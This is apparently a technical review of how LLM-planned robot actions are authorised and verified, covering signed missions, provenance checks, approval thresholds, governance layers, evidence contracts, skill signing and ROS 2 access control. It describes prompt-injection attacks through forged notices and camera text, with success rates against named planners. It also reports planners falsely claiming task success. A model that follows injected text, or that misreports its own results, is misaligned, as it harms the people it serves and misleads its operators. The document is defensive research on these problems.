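The planner reads the printed notice and proposes driving to Station 103. The normaliser rewrites the proposal as a typed record a, and AuthGuard-R evaluates it in the current state s at time t:

Auth(M, a, s, t) = C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ … ∧ Cₘ

Each C is a check that is either true or false, and ∧ means "and", so a single failure causes a rejection. In the table below, the robot's name, the speeds and the time of the proposal are illustrative.

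| Check | Signed mission | Proposed action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Robot R1 | Robot R1 | Pass |
| Action and tool | Drive, carry, sense obstacles | Drive | Pass |
| Object | Package P1 | Package P1 | Pass |
| Place | Desk A, public corridor, Station 101 | Station 103 | Fail |
| Limits | At most 1 m/s | 0.8 m/s | Pass |
| Time | Before 14:30 | 14:12 | Pass |
| State | P1 is on board | P1 is on board | Pass |
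| Provenance of the destination | Operator | Camera | Fail |

These checks don't use the planner's explanation for the change, however persuasive it may be. AuthGuard-R rejects the action and returns a reason code, such as `PROVENANCE_DENIED`. The robot can then ask the operator what to do.

If Station 101 has closed, the operator confirms and signs a new version of the mission with Station 103 as the destination, and the old version becomes invalid. The planner can then propose the same drive, and both of the failed checks pass. Chepuri and Srivastava pair forged changes with genuine ones in their benchmark, because a verifier that refused every change would leave medicine undelivered whenever a station closed. The operator has to check the closure before signing, because signing without phoning Station 101 would authorise the drive that AuthGuard-R had just blocked, even if the notice was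 forged.

### Which channel may set which field

The provenance labels are operator, supervisor, trusted sensor, camera, audio, retrieval, memory and model. For each field f, the policy defines AllowedSrc(f), the set of labels whose data may influence that field. Chepuri and Srivastava treat the final destination, the identity of the object, permission to record and the number of approvals as privileged fields. Only an authenticated operator or supervisor may set these, and changing one requires a newly signed mission. A trusted sensor may update the robot's position or report an obstacle. Camera text, overheard speech, retrieved documents, memory and the model's own output can inform the planner but cannot alter the mission.

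A label doesn't show whether a value is true. A genuine closure notice and a forged one both get the label "camera". If another robot writes "Station 101 closed" to the shared store, the entry gets the label "memory", however reliable that robot is.

For the trip to Station 103, the provenance check is redundant because the place check fails anyway. It matters when a permitted value comes from the wrong channel. Suppose the operator expects trouble and signs a mission that allows either station. AuthGuard-R supports signed alternatives, but it is unclear whether the robot may then use the printed notice to choose between them. Read strictly, the rule would forbid this, since the choice of destination would come from the camera.

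*MobileGrail* (2026), which deals with agents that operate phones, has a more precise rule for such cases. Information the agent finds may fill in a detail the user left open, but may not add an operation. If a user asks for the address of a hotel booking in tomorrow's calendar entry, the agent may take the address from the booking confirmation, and it records the source. If the user says "do what Ella tells you", a message from Ella still can't authorise a transfer to her account. A hospital would probably want a stricter version, in which a reading from a trusted door sensor could determine which of two signed stations is used, but text on a sheet of paper could not.

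The labels also have to come from software that the planner can't influence. In the tests of AuthGuard-R, the test program assigned them. Assigning them is harder on a working robot, because the planner may read the mission and the notice as one text and then output "Station 103" with no reliable record of which sentence it came from. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a solution for software agents. Each tool server signs its result together with a description of the call that produced it. Before the next call runs, a separate program verifies those signatures, works out what each argument should be and compares this with what the agent supplied. A map server could sign its outputs in the same way, but a sentence paraphrased by the model would no longer match any signed value.

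### More approvals for riskier actions

One operator's signature is enough for driving along a public corridor. For other actions, AuthGuard-R calculates a risk score ρ(a, s) from the type of action, the region, the object, the force, the effect on privacy and the robot's current state. Two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, then determine how many people must approve:

| Risk score | Approvals needed | Example |
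|---|---|---|
| ρ < τ₁ | 1 | Driving along a public corridor |
| τ₁ ≤ ρ < τ₂ | 2 | Entering a restricted area |
| ρ ≥ τ₂ | k out of n designated people | Handling hazardous material |

For the highest level, the approvers can use a threshold signature, which takes at least k of the n key holders to produce, so someone who steals fewer than k keys cannot forge one. If approvals are missing, AuthGuard-R requests them instead of rejecting the action outright. The normaliser translates every proposal into a standard action type before the risk score is calculated, so the planner can't lower the score by calling a restricted room "the shortcut".

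An approval expires and applies to only one action in one mission version, so a supervisor who lets the robot into one storeroom has not approved its entry to the others. Chepuri and Srivastava leave the formula for ρ and the threshold values to each deployment, so a hospital would have to decide how filming a corridor compares with carrying a chemical.

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a simpler scheme for software agents. The person who signs the permissions marks each one as automatic, needing confirmation, or forbidden, so no risk score is necessary. A person asked to confirm an action sees it next to the clause that triggered the request. Racioppi plans to measure how long people take to confirm and how often they give up, but has no results yet. These measurements seem important for robots too, since supervisors who receive dozens of requests a day may stop reading them.

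### Used tokens, other robots and altered logs

A token's signature remains valid after the delivery, so someone could present the token again the next day and send the robot on another trip. AuthGuard-R prevents this with a registry that marks each mission as issued, active, completed, revoked or expired. Once P1 has arrived, the registry marks the mission as completed and AuthGuard-R rejects any further action under that token. This works only if the registry survives crashes. If a technician restores it from that morning's backup, missions completed since then may become active again. Chepuri and Srivastava recommend a counter that can only increase, or a checkpoint on a separate trusted machine.

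Each token also names one robot. AuthGuard-R compares that name with an identity stored securely on the robot, since an attacker could alter a name sent over the network. Without this check, a token that lets a small service robot move an object might also work on an industrial arm that accepts the same command but moves with far more force.

Because of this binding, if a robot breaks down halfway through a delivery, another robot can't finish it until the operator signs a new mission. Racioppi allows an agent to pass part of its authority to another agent if the new permissions are no broader and last no longer than the original ones, and if any action that needed human confirmation still needs it. A robot fleet could use a similar rule for handovers, but AuthGuard-R doesn't include one.

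AuthGuard-R records every decision in a log. Entry number i contains the fingerprint

Lᵢ = H(Lᵢ₋₁ ‖ mission ‖ i ‖ aᵢ ‖ sᵢ ‖ tᵢ ‖ dᵢ ‖ eᵢ)

where a, s and t are the action, state and time, d is the decision, and e summarises the evidence, such as the provenance labels and the reason code. Every fingerprint includes the previous one, so an attacker who edits the entry for 14:12 changes all the fingerprints after it. The attacker could still replace the whole log with a new, consistent one. To prevent this, AuthGuard-R regularly signs the latest fingerprint or stores it with a separate trusted service. Entries made since the last of these anchors could still disappear unnoticed.

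A log of hospital deliveries also contains sensitive details. Racioppi suggests storing only a hash of each sensitive value. The log then doesn't reveal the value, but an auditor who later receives it can check it against the hash.

### What the soundness theorem guarantees

Chepuri and Srivastava prove that an attacker has almost no chance of getting AuthGuard-R to accept an action outside the missions that the operator signed. The theorem gives the attacker a great deal of power. The attacker controls the planner completely, writes everything the robot reads, and can obtain genuine signatures on any number of other missions. The bound is:

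P(bypass) ≤ P(forged signature) + P(hash collision)

A hash collision occurs when two different missions have the same fingerprint. For modern signature schemes and hash functions, both probabilities on the right are negligible against any attacker with realistic computing power.

The proof considers the two ways a bypass could happen. If the operator never signed the mission in the token, the attacker must have forged a signature or found a collision. If the operator did sign it, the accepted action must lie outside what the mission permits, which the proof excludes by assuming the policy checker is correct. So the cryptography ensures only that the mission is authentic. The comparison between action and mission, where the Station 103 trip fails, depends on ordinary code being correct.

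Applying the result to a physical robot requires two more assumptions. First, the recorded state must be correct. If it places the robot at Station 101 when the robot is actually at Station 103, the robot will pass the place check and hand over the package at Station 103. Second, the normaliser must translate tool calls accurately. If it gives two different calls the same typed record, AuthGuard-R may approve one and the robot may perform the other.

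The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the package arrives. A false notice telling all robots to wait for a wet floor to dry could delay P1 until after 14:30, and the mission probably allows waiting. Chepuri and Srivastava describe such attacks but do not test them.

### The hand-built tests

For their first experiment, Chepuri and Srivastava wrote eleven unauthorised actions and seven harmless ones, although their breakdown of the unauthorised actions by category adds up to ten. Some unauthorised actions changed the destination, object, region, tool or numeric limits. Others misused provenance, used an old token or another robot's token, or lacked an approval. A safety check alone accepted all eleven unauthorised actions. With AuthGuard-R added, the system rejected them all and accepted all seven harmless actions.

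The safety check was certain to fail because Chepuri and Srivastava chose actions that satisfied its rules. The test shows that safe but unauthorised actions exist and that the code catches these examples, but not how common such actions are in practice. The test also included only seven harmless actions. Even with no refusals among them, the true rate of wrongful refusal could be as high as about 35%, at 95% confidence.

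### Two planners under attack

In the second experiment, language models produced the actions. Chepuri and Srivastava ran 240 trials, split equally between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. The planner received a mission and an untrusted observation, such as camera text or a speech transcript, that tried to change the mission. In half of the trials, the attack followed a fixed template and became more insistent over up to three rounds. In the other half, a second copy of the planner's model read the planner's last answer and revised the attack. The table gives the number of trials in which the planner produced an action outside the mission.

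| What the attack tried to change | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, such as the destination | 1 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Tool or capability | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Object | 17 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Source treated as authoritative | 2 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Region | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Numeric limit | 3 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Total | 23 of 120 | 86 of 120 |

Adaptive attacks made little difference for Claude Haiku 4.5, which broke the mission in 12 of 60 trials, compared with 11 under the fixed templates. They were less effective than the templates against Qwen2.5 7B, which broke the mission in 36 of 60 trials, compared with 50. AuthGuard-R rejected all 109 of the actions that broke the mission.

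If a hospital relied on its planner to ignore forged notices, one planner model would protect it fairly well against a changed destination and the other hardly at all. Even the more resistant model usually accepted a substituted object, which could mean the wrong medicine.

Chepuri and Srivastava counted a trial only if the planner's action changed a protected field of the mission. AuthGuard-R is built to reject exactly such actions, so anything below 109 rejections would have meant a bug. The 109 rejections are evidence that the roughly 1,800 lines of Python work as designed, but they show little about whether a real mission would contain the right fields. No planner produced an action with a forbidden tool, so these trials never tested the check for forbidden tools.

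If the trials were independent, zero failures in 109 trials would still be compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 2.8%, at 95% confidence. They probably weren't independent, because each category had ten repetitions per model and method, and a planner that gives the same wrong answer in every repetition keeps testing the same line of code.

Chepuri and Srivastava also wrote both the policies and the attacks. They evaluated AuthGuard-R without a physical robot, a simulator or a ROS 2 execution loop, so the experiments barely test the assumptions about trusted state and faithful translation. They call the results preliminary and leave these tests to future work.

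Newer models seem harder to mislead, at least in some ways. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) placed injected instructions on notes, labels and screens in front of robot arms. With no added safeguard, four planners, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, followed them in 1 of 144 simulated runs, and five planners followed none in ten runs on a physical arm. But these instructions were for dangerous acts, such as putting a knife into someone's hand, which a model can refuse because of the danger alone. It would not have that reason to refuse a notice telling it to send medicine to the next station.

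### A condition that nobody wrote down

One action got past AuthGuard-R during the runs with Claude Haiku 4.5. The planner proposed returning to base, which the robot was supposed to do only if a trusted sensor reported a low battery. AuthGuard-R accepted the action because the mission policy omitted that condition. Chepuri and Srivastava then added the condition and replayed the same action, which AuthGuard-R rejected. They don't say whether the 109 rejections include this one.

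The theorem still held, because the action was within the policy as written. The error could have come from the operator, the compiler or whoever designed the mission format, and no signature would have revealed it. Chepuri and Srivastava noticed it because they knew what they had intended, but a nurse who saw a robot drive back to its base would probably assume it was supposed to.

Operator confirmation is the main protection against such gaps, but people are better at spotting a wrong entry than a missing one. An operator who wanted Station 101 will probably notice "Destination: Station 103". The same operator may not notice that something is missing from a list of permitted actions that includes "return to base", because the list looks complete. Narrow missions reduce the damage. If the mission had not permitted a return to base, the robot would have had to ask the operator first, which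 would have added an interruption.

### Permission that ends during a motion

AuthGuard-R checks an action before it starts, and driving to a nurse station may take several minutes. If the operator cancels the mission while the robot is in the corridor, the next action fails, but the AuthGuard-R paper describes no way to interrupt the current one. *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for a simulated 30-tonne excavator, with a design that builds on AuthGuard-R's distinction between physical checks and permission.

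The system issues a single-use permit containing fingerprints of the action, the exact planned motion, the robot's starting state and the mission. Immediately before the motion starts, a program checks the permission again and measures how far the joints have drifted since approval. The program blocks changes to permissions while it does this, so nobody can revoke one between the check and the start. The check has to allow some drift, because all 52 delayed starts in the digging tests involved tiny joint movements, and requiring an identical position would have meant refusing every one.

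Heydari Shahna and colleagues then compared several versions of the checks on 552 attacks and 120 harmless requests:

| Checks in use | Unauthorised motions started |
|---|---|
| Physical checks only | 504 |
| Physical checks and mission limits | 240 |
| Full checks at approval, but only the permit's validity at the start | 120 |
| Full system without provenance checks | 48 |
| Full system | 0 |

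The full system also accepted all 120 harmless requests, and its checks took a median of 0.5 milliseconds per case. Chepuri and Srivastava report no timings. Removing the provenance checks let 48 attack cases through, which is useful evidence that these checks catch attacks the other rules miss. As with AuthGuard-R, though, the same group wrote the attacks and the defence. The total number of cases also overstates their variety, because they consist of 23 types of attack with 24 variations each. Every count in the table is a multiple of 24, which suggests that each type either always worked or never did.

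Adding mission limits to the physical checks was enough when the only problem was a misled planner. In tests with two small Qwen2.5 models, nearly all of the attacked prompts led to an unauthorised command when nothing checked it. The physical checks and mission limits together stopped all of these commands and still let through every command from the 30 clean prompts in each test. Checks beyond these matter when someone withdraws a permission or substitutes another motion after approval.

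During a motion, the system checks the permission every 10 milliseconds of simulated time. In one set of tests, the operator closed a dumping site while the excavator was already swinging a full bucket towards it. A system that checked only at the start emptied up to 1.23 cubic metres of soil onto the closed site. With repeated checks, no soil landed there if the operator closed the site before dumping began, and at most 0.33 cubic metres landed if the operator closed it during dumping.

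Stopping also needs planning, because freezing the arm's target position in mid-swing overloaded the motor and made the arm swing back by about 25 degrees. The system therefore calculates a smooth stop that also curls the bucket to keep the soil in. This calculation took a median of 142 milliseconds. Heydari Shahna and colleagues paused the simulation during the calculation, but a real excavator would keep swinging during that time.

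## Checking tool calls and what they achieved

A signed mission determines whether the hospital robot may hand over package P1 at Station 101, but not whether the handover succeeds. *PhyAgentOS* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that tries to grasp a cup but closes its gripper on empty air. Three checks still give positive results. The controller reports that the arm followed its path within tolerance, a predictive model's forecast agrees with the observation, and the planner's tool calls all return without an error.

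PhyAgentOS, a software platform for such robots, groups actions into sessions and checks each session twice. A preflight check tests whether the skill and the robot are compatible. Afterwards, a verifier examines the evidence and returns success, failure or replan, regardless of what the controller reported. Compatibility does not imply permission, since a robot can be compatible with a skill that it is not allowed to use in a patient's room.

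### How a runtime layer admits a call

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) puts permission checks and monitoring into one runtime governance layer, a program between the planner and the robot that stays active while a call runs. The planner can't command the motors. It can only request a capability package, which combines a skill with a machine-readable description. For `grasp_object`, the description lists the inputs, the preconditions (the object is visible and the arm is ready), the expected result, the required permission, the level of risk and the environments in which the skill may run. It also includes a way to undo the action, which is to release the object and retract the arm.

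The layer's state at any moment has four parts:

R = (Π, Γ, Ω, Λ)

Π is the set of policies in force. Γ is the context (the environment and who currently has authority). Ω is the telemetry from the robot, and Λ is the record of interventions such as approvals, interruptions and rollbacks. The policies depend on a profile of the environment. A simulation profile relaxes the force limits, while a profile for rooms shared with people requires approvals and closes off some zones. An operator can move the same planner from a simulator to a ward by changing the profile.

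Each request goes through two checks. Admission checks whether the capability exists, whether the operator has registered it for this environment and whether the request has the necessary permissions. It then accepts, rejects or defers the request, or escalates it to a person. The policy check examines parameters such as speed, force and location, and returns allow, modify, deny or escalate. "Modify" lets the layer reduce the force of a grasp without asking the planner for a new plan. A modification could also slow a delivery until it misses the 14:30 deadline, so a modified call probably needs to be compared with the mission again.

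During execution, a watcher compares the telemetry with the policies and can pause the robot, stop it, roll the action back or hand control to a person. In Qin and colleagues' example, someone walks up to a robot in the middle of a grasp. The layer pauses the grasp, brings in a human supervisor and resumes when the person who approached has moved away. The operator also chooses whether people must approve every call, must approve only escalated calls, can interrupt or take over at any time, or can only review the record afterwards.

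Qin and colleagues prove that no request reaches the robot without passing both checks. The proof is short because it assumes that the robot accepts commands only from the governance layer. In a real building, most of the work is making that assumption true, since the proof doesn't apply if any other program can send commands to the motors.

### What the governance trials measured

Qin and colleagues tested each method in 1,000 simulated trials of a robot arm on a mobile base. In half the trials, the planner attempted something unauthorised, such as entering a forbidden zone. The other half began with a permitted action and then went wrong in one of six ways, for example through excessive force or a person coming too close.

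| Method | Unauthorised actions blocked | Violations detected during execution | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No governance | 0% | 0% | 33.4% |
| Fixed rules before execution | 59.5% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Safety checks inside each capability | 59.5% | 35.1% | 58.0% |
| RoboGuard-style filter | 96.2% | 0% | 38.3% |
| Full governance layer | 96.2% | 61.3% | 90.7% |

The two 96.2% figures are necessarily equal because Qin and colleagues built their version of RoboGuard on the same admission and policy code. In a separate test, removing only the admission check cut the blocking rate from 97.2% to 50.9%, and removing only the policy check cut it to 56.7%. The full layer refused none of the 493 authorised actions, which Qin and colleagues attribute to the clear distinction between permitted and forbidden actions in the simulation. They expect wrongful refusals in real use.

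The detection rate is very little evidence of how well real monitoring would work. The simulated watcher detects each violation with a preset probability, rather than having to recognise it in sensor data. That probability is 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 depending on the environment and averages 0.6, so the measured rate of 61.3% mostly reflects the setting.

The watcher detected only 24.8% of the cases in which a person came close, because it ignores people in every profile except the one for shared rooms. This also affects another main result, a fall in "unsafe continuation" from 100% to 22.2%. If 38.7% of violations went undetected, the 22.2% must leave some of them out. Apparently, a robot that carried on beside someone did not count as unsafe when its profile told the watcher to ignore people. In a test at different sensitivities, the detected and continuing violations add up to 79.6% at every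 reported setting up to 0.6, and to 96.4% at 0.8 and above, where the watcher starts reacting to people. The difference of about 17 points matches the one sixth of violations that involved a person.

The layer blocked every risky request that lacked approval when human override was switched on, and let every such request through when it was off. Approvals were drawn at random, so this tests whether the layer enforces approval decisions, not how well supervisors make them. Rollback succeeded in only 53.3% of attempts, partly because some capabilities, such as inspecting an area, make no physical change that could be reversed.

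### Software calls and physical calls

Checks on tool calls are also common in software that doesn't control robots. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a general version for agents that send emails, issue refunds or change cloud servers. Faramesh first rewrites each request in a canonical form, so that two requests differing only in the order of their fields become the same string of bytes. It hashes that string and evaluates the request against a numbered version of the policy and a fingerprint of the system's state. It then permits the request, denies it or defers to a person. The tool runs only if it receives a signed record bound to that hash, policy version and state.

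Fatmi tested this on one workstation. The median decision took 2.24 milliseconds, and 95% took less than 9.61. All 10,000 direct tool calls made without an artifact failed, as did all 10,000 attempts to reuse an old artifact for a different request. A million duplicate requests from 64 parallel workers caused no double execution. When Fatmi made the check time out or switched it off, all 200 requests were denied or deferred. Fatmi also reports that the check covered 99.93% of execution attempts in normal operation, which by the paper's own formula means that about 7 in 10,000 ran without a valid artifact. This fits poorly with the other results, and Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests introduced deliberately in the test.

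These tests measure whether a call can get around the check and whether the check is consistent. Fatmi deliberately leaves out whether the call was sensible. The tests also don't cover what happens once the tool runs. Three parts of the design are harder to use on a robot.

A robot's state changes constantly, so an artifact would have to allow some drift, as the excavator's permits do. A robot may also have good reason to repeat an action with identical parameters, such as closing the same cabinet twice in an afternoon, whereas sending the same invoice email twice is usually a mistake. A rule that lets each canonical action run only once would need an extra field to distinguish an intended second closing from an accidental duplicate.

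The third difference is that nobody can cancel a motion instantly. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, a literature review by the head of the company STATE16, works through a warehouse robot's stopping distance:

d = vτ + v² / (2b) + m

Here v is the speed, τ the delay before braking begins, b the braking deceleration and m a safety margin. At 1.2 m/s, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking at 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 metres, the robot needs 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.95 metres. If a pallet blocks the view and only 0.8 metres are reliably clear, the check should refuse the motion, even if the destination is sensible. But if an outdated map shows an open aisle, the same check passes. The software then keeps running normally while the robot acts on wrong information about the aisle, which Or calls a silent failure.

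### A contract that includes the result

A check before the call can't detect a door that sticks or a reading that arrives late. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ADF-EA*, a system from Huawei, therefore extend the check to what happens afterwards. Each capability c has a device capability contract with four parts:

C = (I, E, V, R)

| Part | What it states | Example: a heating device |
|---|---|---|
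| I, invocation conditions | When the call is admissible | The requested temperature is between 20 and 100 °C |
| E, intended effects | What the call should bring about | A temperature of 79 to 81 °C |
| V, evidence requirements | Which observations prove the effect | Three readings in a row, one second apart, none older than 20 seconds, from a sensor other than the heater |
| R, interruption rules | What may happen if something goes wrong | Take more readings, or switch to another device under certain conditions |

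The planner uses a readable version of the contract to choose its actions, and the runtime uses the same contract to authorise them. A reply such as "done" from the device is recorded as proof that the call took place, but never as evidence that the water or other contents are hot. A violation of SafeGate's contract halts the robot, whereas the fourth part of Li and colleagues' contract lets it continue in some circumstances.

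### What the robot may do next at the cabinet

Li and colleagues explain the interruption rules with a household task. The robot has to pick up an object, open a cabinet, put the object inside and close the cabinet. Three things go wrong in different runs:

| What happened | Latest evidence | Permitted next step |
|---|---|---|
| The robot tried to open the cabinet | A fresh reading shows that the door never opened | Retry, if the contract allows it and a retry remains |
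| The robot opened the cabinet, a reading confirmed this, and the door later closed | A fresh reading shows a closed door | Open it again as a repair, then place the object |
| The robot placed the object | No valid reading shows whether the object is inside | Look again or stop, but don't place it again |

In the first two rows the robot faces a closed door and the planner issues the same command. Only the history differs, and it changes what the command costs. Let p be the number of physical actions the robot has left, v the number of extra observations and r the number of retries for this operation. Then

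retry: (p, v, r) → (p − 1, v, r − 1)

repair: (p, v, r) → (p − 1, v, r)

In the second row, the first attempt to open the door succeeded, so the repair doesn't count as another failure. A planner with no retries left could exploit this by relabelling its next attempt as a repair. ADF-EA therefore allows a repair only if evidence has confirmed the earlier effect, no attempt at the operation is still unresolved, the next action depends on the effect, and a fresh reading shows that the effect no longer holds. An expired reading isn't enough. If the door is still open, ADF-EA rejects another opening as redundant.

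In the third row the robot also can't close the cabinet, because closing depends on a confirmed placement. Li and colleagues prove that no rule can avoid this problem entirely. Ideally, a robot would never claim a false success, never perform the action twice and always finish. But suppose the object is in the cabinet in one history and not in another, and every observation available to the robot is the same in both. To finish in the history where the object is missing, the robot must try again. It has the same information in the other history, so it tries again there too and performs the action twice. Choosing at random doesn't help, and neither does waiting if no new information arrives.

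ADF-EA gives up on finishing. For a robot that dispenses tablets this seems clearly right, because a double dose is worse than a late one. For closing a drawer it would be fussy, but the argument applies only where a duplicate does harm. Li and colleagues find a similar choice in the documentation of ROSClaw, an open-source program for running robot actions. After an interruption, ROSClaw records the outcome as unknown, requests an emergency stop and waits for an operator to review the case. (A separate research paper also uses the name ROSClaw, for a system that finds a robot's capabilities, validates actions before they run and logs them.)

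Li and colleagues tested the cases in the second and third rows with a language-model planner in AI2-THOR, the household simulator that Obi and colleagues also used. In three runs, the simulator closed a container after the robot had opened it. Each time, ADF-EA allowed one repair and the robot finished the task. In three other runs, the robot placed the object in the container but the simulator withheld the evidence. ADF-EA stopped four attempts to repeat the placement, and the planner eventually gave up with the object inside and the container still open.

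### ADF-EA against other checks

The main comparison uses no language model, only a simple simulated device whose properties are either true or false. Li and colleagues wrote 17 test conditions, such as a late reading, a reading from the wrong object or an attempt to exceed the budget. The method should complete the task in 14 of them, and the other 3 test whether it stops.

Li and colleagues compared ADF-EA with three other methods. ToolGate checks logical conditions before and after each call and updates its record of the world only when the second check passes. Verified Tool Calls checks whether a call with an unclear outcome worked before repeating it. "Direct" forwards every request. They rebuilt ToolGate and Verified Tool Calls from their published algorithms.

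| | ADF-EA | ToolGate | Verified Tool Calls | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed with valid evidence, out of 14 | 14 | 9 | 12 | 11 |
| Completed with valid evidence and no forbidden call on the way, out of 14 | 14 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Forbidden calls in all 17 conditions | 0 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Needless stops, out of 14 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Verified Tool Calls does reasonably well in the first row, but in 8 of its 12 completions it had made a forbidden call earlier, usually by repeating an action without grounds. A score for blocked attacks would not count these calls or ToolGate's five needless stops, because nobody is attacking the robot.

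The conditions favour ADF-EA, though, because several of them test whether a method tracks an unresolved call or a shared budget across requests, which the two published algorithms were not designed to do. The comparison shows that this tracking matters when such faults occur, but does not measure how often they occur. Each method also ran only once per condition, on three closely related tasks.

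ADF-EA did worse than the others in one test. Li and colleagues froze its contracts and code, then created six tasks that combined the same capabilities in new ways. ToolGate, Verified Tool Calls and Direct completed all six, and ADF-EA completed five. The task it failed required one property to remain false. The property was false from the start, but ADF-EA still required an action that would make it false and failed before the task began.

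Li and colleagues then connected ADF-EA to five frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph and Google's Agent Development Kit. They ran 15 faulty household tasks in each framework, once with ADF-EA and once with Direct, for 150 runs in total. All runs used the same language model for planning.

- In 50 runs per method, a retry or a new observation could solve the problem. ADF-EA completed all 50, and so did Direct.
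- In the other 25 runs per method, the program or device needed for a later step was unavailable and no substitute was allowed. Both methods stopped every time. Before stopping, Direct made 50 calls to the unavailable provider, and ADF-EA let none through.

ADF-EA also blocked none of the 197 legitimate requests it received, which is good evidence that its checks don't interfere with permitted work, at least on these 15 tasks. Preventing the 50 calls did not change how many actions the simulated robots carried out, because an unavailable provider can't move anything. The total was 170 under each method.

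In a smaller test, ADF-EA never accepted a planner's false claim of success, a benefit that would matter more to an owner. The planner had to switch off a light, close a door and lock it. The door would not close in six of the 18 runs, and with Direct the planner claimed success in all six. Both results held for the two language models that Li and colleagues tried, although two of the ADF-EA runs with the second model broke off because of network timeouts. ADF-EA also needed more interaction. With the first model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, model calls rose from 89 to 118 because the planner kept proposing actions that ADF-EA refused.

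All of these environments are simulated, and in most of them the evidence comes from the simulator's record of the scene. In the cabinet example, a camera in a dim kitchen would produce far more cases of the third kind, in which the robot can only look again or stop.

### Who vouches for the description

These checks depend on a correct description of each capability. An early version of ADF-EA accepted eight calls aimed at the wrong object because its description of the task didn't connect actions with their targets. After Li and colleagues added that connection, without changing the checking code, ADF-EA rejected all 26 mismatched calls in a fresh set.

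A description can also be dishonest. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard in which a server lists its tools and may add annotations about how they behave. Li and colleagues point out that the specification requires clients to distrust these annotations unless they trust the server. If an unknown server labelled its door-opening tool low-risk, and a governance layer used that label to decide whether a supervisor must approve the call, the tool's supplier would be setting the hospital's approval policy.

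Somebody must then decide which suppliers to trust. Largely the same group that designed the governance layer proposes leaving this to each site. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces*, imagine an app store for robot skills in which publishers sign their packages. Each site keeps a folder T with the public keys of the publishers it trusts. In strict mode, the site installs a package m with signature σ and public key k only if

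Verify(k, H(m), σ) is true and k ∈ T

The first condition is a signature check like the one for a mission token. The second shows that this site trusts the publisher. Neither needs a network connection, which suits sites that keep their robots offline. The store itself does not check signatures.

In a test with five packages, publisher A had signed three, B one and C one. A site that trusted A and B installed four packages, a site that trusted A and C installed a different set of four, and a site that trusted only C installed one. A hospital could therefore accept only publishers that its regulator has cleared, while a warehouse uses the same store with a different list. An attacker who adds a key to one site's folder does not affect the other sites. But withdrawing trust from a publisher means deleting its key at every site, and any site that is missed will keep installing that publisher's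 packages.

Qin and colleagues ran 1,000 trials of each of five attacks in strict mode. The check rejected every package from an unknown publisher, every altered package, every forged signature and every package from a publisher whose key the site had removed. It rejected 966 of the 1,000 attempts to install an old version with a known weakness, but only because the site had set a minimum version. The 34 that got through used version numbers with unusual spaces or suffixes. The minimum version setting is off by default, and without it every attempt to install an old version succeeded.

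The default mode is much weaker because it installs unsigned packages with a warning, although it rejects a package whose signature doesn't match. An attacker could apparently alter a package and delete its signature file, and the site would install it as an unsigned package.

Strict mode still doesn't verify that a skill's description is true. A trusted publisher can sign a grasping skill that uses twice the stated force, and Qin and colleagues place malicious code from a trusted publisher outside their threat model. They offer an extension that requires several parties, such as the manufacturer, the customer and a regulator, to all sign before a site installs anything. This protects against one stolen key, but it protects against a wrong force limit only if at least one signer has measured the gripper.

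## Restricting live data streams and mission instructions

A grasping skill from a trusted publisher can pass every check on its actions and still read the ward camera while it runs. Preventing this requires separate rules for the data streams.

The software on a ROS 2 robot consists of many small programs called nodes, which exchange data through named topics. A camera driver publishes each image to a topic such as `/ward_camera/image`, and every node that subscribes to the topic receives a copy. The driver's code doesn't specify which nodes subscribe, so engineers can add a node without changing the existing ones. ROS 2 delivers messages through the Data Distribution Service (DDS), an industrial standard that works without a central server.

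By default, DDS lets any program join the exchange without proving its identity, as Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues (2022) explain in *SROS2*, and sends messages unencrypted. Someone with a laptop on the hospital's network could therefore subscribe to the robot's camera or position data and track the robot around the ward.

### Identities, enclaves and signed files

SROS2 is a set of tools for enabling and configuring DDS Security, the part of the DDS standard that covers authentication, access control and encryption. The operator first creates two certificate authorities, which are signing keys that every robot is set up to trust. The identity authority signs a certificate for each participant. When two participants meet, each challenges the other to prove it holds the private key for its certificate.

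The permissions authority signs two kinds of file. A governance file applies to the whole system and specifies whether unauthenticated programs may join and which parts of each message to encrypt. A permissions file lists the topics that one enclave may publish to or subscribe to. An enclave is one or more programs that share an identity and a set of permissions. Anyone who holds the permissions authority's private key can write new permissions, so that key should never be stored on a robot.

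Encryption stops eavesdroppers from bypassing the read rules. Participants agree on a shared secret during authentication and derive their encryption keys from it, so a program that hasn't authenticated can capture the camera's packets but not decrypt them.

### A policy for the navigation program

The hospital robot's navigation program needs the laser scanner and the corridor map. It doesn't need the ward camera. In the policy format that White and Fazzari (2019) specify in *ROS 2 Access Control Policies*, the rules might be:

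```xml
<enclave path="/navigation">
  <profiles>
    <profile ns="/" node="navigation">
      <topics subscribe="ALLOW">
        <topic>scan</topic>
        <topic>map</topic>
      </topics>
      <topics subscribe="DENY">
        <topic>ward_camera/image</topic>
      </topics>
      <topics publish="ALLOW">
        <topic>cmd_vel</topic>
      </topics>
    </profile>
  </profiles>
</enclave>
```

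The last rule lets the program send speed commands to the wheels. The listing leaves out a few housekeeping topics that every node needs. SROS2 converts the policy into a permissions file, which the operator signs and copies to the robot. If the navigation program then tries to subscribe to the camera, DDS blocks the subscription. In the example from *Setting access controls* in the ROS 2 documentation, a node that tries to use a topic outside its permissions fails to launch, but only if the operator has set the security strategy to "Enforce".

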